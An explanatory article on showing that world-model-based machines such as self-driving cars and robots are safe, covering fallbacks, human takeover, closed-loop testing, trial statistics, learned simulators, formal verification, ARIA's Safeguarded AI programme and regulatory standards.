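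In a chemical plant, shutting everything down at once can turn off equipment that keeps the plant safe. If a reaction releases heat, the fallback may need to stop the feed but keep the cooling pump running, because the material already in the reactor can still overheat it. A safe shutdown is then a sequence of actions whose correct order depends on the temperature, the pressure and which pumps are working.

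A monitor therefore has to check the whole path to a safe state. For the plant, it must check that there is enough cooling to complete the shutdown. If the fallback needs five minutes of cooling and the backup power lasts only three, the controller must switch to it before the main power fails.

### What human takeover can add

People can recognise situations that the designers did not anticipate. A driver may understand a police officer's gestures, and somebody beside the car can look underneath it. A person can also decide that a task should end, even if every action so far has passed the filter.

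But a person is a poor final safeguard when the deadline is short. The car behind the braking bus has 0.8 s to start full braking. If the software sounds an alarm after 0.3 s and the driver needs another 1.5 s to look up, understand the situation and brake, full braking starts 1 s too late. The automatic fallback has to handle the immediate danger, and the person can take over once there is time.

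An operator who rarely has to intervene may also stop paying attention, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. Communication delays slow a remote operator's response, and the operator may depend on the same cameras that missed the hazard.

Human commands can themselves be unsafe. In one test by Nakamura and colleagues, a person remotely controlled a robot arm that was holding an open bag of sweets by its closed end. A sharp upward pull spilled the sweets when the robot ran without the LatentSafe filter, but with the filter, the robot overrode the pull and kept them in the bag.

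Engineers have to decide whether a person may override the safety filter. Without an override, the filter could stop a driver from crossing a solid line to escape a fire. But if the driver can always override it, the filter can't prevent a mistake made in panic. The rule can depend on the action. For example, a car could let anyone command a stop at low speed, but require a remote operator to confirm that nobody is under the car before it moves again after a collision.

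## How can safety be shown before deployment?

A good result for one part of a car, such as its model or safety filter, doesn't show that the whole car is safe. Wang and colleagues sort safety evidence into four levels (prediction, planning, behaviour and sustained operation). For the car behind the bus, the table lists a claim at each level and a way the car could still be unsafe even if that claim is true.

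| Level | Claim | How the car could still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | In 95% of held-out recordings, the predicted gap is within 0.5 m of the true one | The other 5% include every bus that braked hard |
| Planning | In every recorded situation, the planner prefers a plan that avoids contact | The brakes respond 0.3 s later than the planner assumes |
| Behaviour | The car stopped behind the bus in 1,000 track tests | The track was dry and the sensors were clean |
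| Sustained operation | The fleet drove for a year, and its monitors caught every fault in time | The next software update changes the model |

Accurate predictions are weak evidence of good planning, because a planner's search can favour the cases that the model gets wrong. Good behaviour also does not prove that the model is accurate. A car may stop safely in every test only because its safety filter corrected a bad prediction each time.

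Wang and colleagues treat a claim as incomplete unless it states the operating conditions, the software version, the measure, the tests and the highest level of evidence reached. For example, researchers tested the driving model OccWorld by comparing its predictions and planned paths with recordings. Wang and colleagues count this as evidence about prediction and planning, but not about how safely a car would drive with the model.

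Testing also requires a way to judge whether each result is safe. A simulator can leave out the same hazards that the system under test misses, human labellers can disagree, and a learned judge, such as the safety function that scored the ACoFi filter, can make errors.

### Replay and closed-loop tests

The cheapest way to test driving software is to replay recordings and compare the software's decisions with the human driver's. Suppose the bus brakes during a 60-second recording and the driver brakes at once, but the software would start braking one second later. Its decisions match the driver's for 59 of the 60 seconds, a score of 98%.

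On the road, a one-second delay makes the car hit the bus at a closing speed of 6 m/s. The replay doesn't show this collision because the software's decisions don't affect the recording. The next image after the delay still comes from a car that braked in time.

In a closed-loop test, the software's actions change what its sensors detect next. Engineers can run these tests on a track or in a simulator. The late braking then shortens the gap, the software has to respond to the shorter gap, and the test ends in a collision. Replay is still useful for finding errors in perception, since the sensor data are real.

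A closed-loop simulator also needs other road users, and it can't just replay their recorded movements. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a recorded van behind may run into the car, although the van's real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers who react avoid this problem, but another predictive model generates their reactions, and it can also be wrong.

Learned simulators need a further check, because a generated video can look realistic but fail to reflect the car's actions. Wang and colleagues recommend starting from the same state, changing the action and checking that the predicted future changes correctly. A single recording isn't enough for this check, because it shows the outcome of only one action.

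### Faults in twelve models

*The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, a review by Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (October 2025), examines the output of twelve models for faults. Six generate video. Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT produce driving scenes, This&That produces robot scenes, and Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan are general-purpose. The other six produce movements. MILE drives a simulated car, CTG++ and LCTGen generate the paths of surrounding traffic, and RT-1-X, Octo and RoboGen control robot arms.

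The researchers sorted the faults in the videos into five categories: poor image quality, inconsistency over time, breaches of traffic rules, impossible physics and failure to follow the instructions. In one video, a blue car suddenly appeared from the back of a truck. In another, traffic lights floated in the air. They sorted the controllers' faults into failure to follow instructions, collisions, badly coordinated grasps and breaches of traffic rules, such as driving into the oncoming lane.

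The table gives some of the average scores for the videos on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic. The scores in the last column also include image quality and how well the videos follow instructions.

| Model | Consistency over time | Physics | Traffic rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosmos | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
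| This&That | 1.8 | 3.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Vista | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Consistency over time was each model's lowest or joint lowest score. This is a serious fault in a simulator for testing cars, because the test can miss a collision if a pedestrian vanishes between two frames.

The scores are rough because two other AI models assigned them, and Baraldi and colleagues say human annotation remains more reliable. The videos also differed in length and in how much information each model received, so the ranking doesn't reflect model quality alone. The researchers expected shorter videos to score better, but MagicDriveDiT, which can generate the longest videos of the six, came first. They attribute this to its design and the extra information it received about the scene.

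In simulated tests of three robot controllers, Octo moved the correct object in 48% of 288 familiar tasks and put it in the right place in 16%. On 75 tasks with new instructions, these figures fell to 16% and zero. RT-1-X did worse than Octo on the familiar tasks but better on the new ones, where it moved the correct object in 29% and put it in the right place in 4%. RoboGen violated the physics criterion, which includes collisions, in 45.5% of its 11 tasks, compared with 5% each for Octo and RT-1-X.

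These results are weaker evidence about predictive models than the review's title suggests. Octo and RT-1-X choose actions without predicting their outcomes, and they count as world models only under the review's broad definition. Baraldi and colleagues describe faults in the driving controllers, such as a collision between two simulated cars both controlled by MILE, but don't give failure rates. They also didn't test whether the faults in the videos would lead a planner to choose an unsafe action.

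### How many tests without a failure?

The robot arms controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC reached their target position in all 20 trials. If the true chance of failure is *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A robot that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

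To support a failure rate below one in a million at the same confidence, the number of trials *n* without a failure has to satisfy (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731.

For small failure rates, a handy approximation is n ≈ 3/p, which gives 3 million. Any failure during the tests raises the number required:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to support a rate below one in a million |
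|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

Even a system that is three times as safe as required has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials, so its developers would probably have to test for longer.

A car that meets a braking bus once a day would take about 8,200 years to reach 3 million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would take about eight years, and its software will change many times before then. Strictly, each new version needs its own count, because an update can introduce new errors. Developers can argue that some of the old evidence still applies, but they need evidence for that too. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating a fixed set of tests after every update and then running the new version on the road without giving it full control.

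The trials also have to be independent and representative. If engineers run the same 100 situations 30,000 times each, they get 3 million results but learn little about a 101st situation. If the software fails on snow, more tests on dry roads won't reveal the problem.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a bus brakes at full force in one encounter in 10,000, and all of the car's failures occur in those encounters. If the car fails in fewer than one in 100 of them, its overall failure rate is below one in a million. Showing this takes only 299 tests of full-force braking without a failure. But the calculation depends on both assumptions. If buses brake this hard in one encounter in 1,000, the same tests show only that the overall rate is below one in 100,000. If the car can also fail when a bus brakes gently, the tests put no limit on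 the overall rate.

### Testing inside a learned simulator

Concentrated testing needs large numbers of scenes that rarely occur on the road. The Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Genie 3, can generate them. Examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a truck facing the wrong way across the road (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can describe a scene in words, arrange the road layout and other road users, or specify how the car should drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

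The simulator can also generate what the sensors would have recorded if the car had driven differently. Waymo says that older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, fail when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because nobody recorded what the car would see there. The new model fills in the missing parts. This makes closed-loop tests possible in many more situations, but the driving software is then responding partly to the model's predictions, which may be wrong.

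Those guesses can contain the same errors as the software under test, for example if the simulator and the car's planner both learned from recordings in which no bus braked hard. The car can then complete 3 million simulated encounters without a collision, which supports a simulated failure rate below one in a million. If one in 1,000 real buses brakes at full force and the car hits every bus that does, the real failure rate is 1,000 times that limit.

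Genie 3 may reduce this risk because it learned from a large and varied set of videos, in addition to what Waymo's cars recorded. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by Transport Topics said that this lets the company explore situations its fleet has never encountered. But a video of a snowy bridge mainly shows what snow looks like, with little information about how well a particular car's tyres would grip, so a simulator could produce realistic images and still get the braking distance wrong. Waymo also had to train the model further to produce lidar data for its own sensors, so the two sources of data aren't fully separate.

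In its announcement, Waymo includes example videos and describes the new simulator's output as highly realistic. It gives no measurements of how closely the simulated sensor data match real data, whether simulated road users react as real ones do, or how often a result in the simulator matches the result on the road. Waymo has published other safety research, including a 2021 study that simulated how its software would have driven in reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. That study can't validate the new simulator because it predates it.

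Engineers could check the simulator directly by recreating events that real cars have met, without revealing the outcomes to it, and comparing its results with what happened. This is feasible for a braking bus but much harder for a tornado, so engineers have the least evidence of the simulator's accuracy in the rare scenes for which they need it most. Being able to generate a scene also doesn't guarantee that a car will drive safely in it. One of Waymo's examples is a flooded street with floating furniture, and about ten weeks after the announcement, one of the company's cars drove into real flood water.

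### Proofs about a model

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof that covers every case a model allows. Suppose that, in the model, the bus and the car both start at speed *v* and brake at 6 m/s², and the car begins to brake within 0.3 s of the bus. Their braking distances are equal, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.3*v*. A car that keeps a larger gap than this will not hit the bus at any speed. At 15 m/s, the gap must exceed 4.5 m.

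If worn tyres limit the car to 5 m/s², it needs 8.25 m. A car that follows at 5 m may then hit the bus even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes stronger braking than the tyres allow.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems around proofs of this kind. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be a set of equations that people can read and check, instead of a neural network.

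The proof can also give an upper limit on the probability of harm when the world is partly random. One method uses a function called a supermartingale certificate, which assigns a number *W* to every state. *W* is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The verifier proves that, under the model, the expected value of *W* after the next step is never higher than its present value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the value of *W* at the start. If that probability were higher, the expected value of *W* would have to rise at some point.

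If *W* starts at one in a million, the certificate limits the chance of failure to one in a million, which would take about 3 million tests to support. But this limit holds only if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose the model misplaces one millionth of the probability at every step, and the machine takes ten steps a second. Over an hour, the errors can add up to 36,000 millionths, so the proof guarantees only that the chance of failure is below about 3.6%. No proof about the model alone can remove this gap, because the size of the model's error depends on the real world, and engineers have to measure it or argue for it.

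### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is supporting this approach with £59 million, through a programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's proof certificates are meant to verify that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification, and to be easy to check.

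ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical uses, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for the task, but it cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

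Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity first. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Innovate UK Business Connect lists grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for verified security software, with proposals due by 31 October 2026.

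The plan still includes control of physical machines, but only later, as the tools mature. One possible product is a main controller with a run-time monitor and a backup controller, plus a certificate for their combined behaviour. This resembles the Simplex architecture. Ammann also wants to use AI to find certificates like *W*, which are hard to find but much easier to check. A small, trusted program checks them, so engineers don't need to trust the AI that found them.

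HACMS is good evidence that proofs can protect software against attack. It is weaker evidence that proofs can ensure safe driving, because nothing defines what happens on a street as precisely as code defines what a program does.

### Can the model cover the real world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this difference. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, it would be hard to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that some proposals would require a model of human biology far beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on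 AI safety.

Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the proof then has to show that the probability stays within that limit. This answers the charge that proponents promise a failure rate of zero, but the proof still depends on the model, because the probability is calculated from it.

A model can also allow every outcome that might really occur, plus some that can't, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and a proof that covers all of its outcomes also covers the real one. It is hard to include enough possibilities without making every action look unsafe. In the bus example, the car needs a gap of 4.5 m if the model limits the bus's braking to 6 m/s². It needs 23.25 m if the model also allows the bus to stop almost instantly, as a real bus could by hitting a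 stationary lorry. If the model also allows a vehicle from the next lane to cut in at any distance and stop, no gap is large enough.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The commenter also calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second objection is weaker than the first, because a proof establishes only that the machine is safe if the model's assumptions hold, and a monitor can check some of those assumptions during operation. Ammann's thesis includes monitors for this purpose.

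The first objection is more serious for some machines than for others. Engineers can list most of what might happen to a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory, and they can change the surroundings to match the model, for example by keeping people out. On a public road, they would have to anticipate cases as unusual as a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, whose motion Waymo's software mispredicted in 2023. Narrower claims are more practical to prove there. For example, engineers can prove that the system always switches to a fallback controller in time, given a measured limit on brake delay.

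### What standards and regulators ask for

Two safety standards are especially relevant to these cars, and neither sets a single test for developers to pass. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working network mispredicts what a bus will do. Developers have to reduce the risk in the hazardous driving scenarios they know about, and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They choose their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them.

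UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. A developer who relies on simulation has to justify trusting the simulator. The standard also calls for independent assessment, and for measurements during operation that would reveal if a safety claim is false. It is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

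Regulators differ in how much they require before deployment. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA has traditionally not approved driving software in advance. It relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, so it gets much of its evidence after the cars are on the road. States can require more, such as California, which issues separate permits for driverless testing and public deployment and can suspend or restrict them.

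Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A 2022 European Union regulation requires approval before fully automated vehicles go on sale. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle, and a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulator is credible.

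The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet that rate, using driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to reach that total, so most of the evidence before approval has to come from simulation, track tests and arguments about the design.
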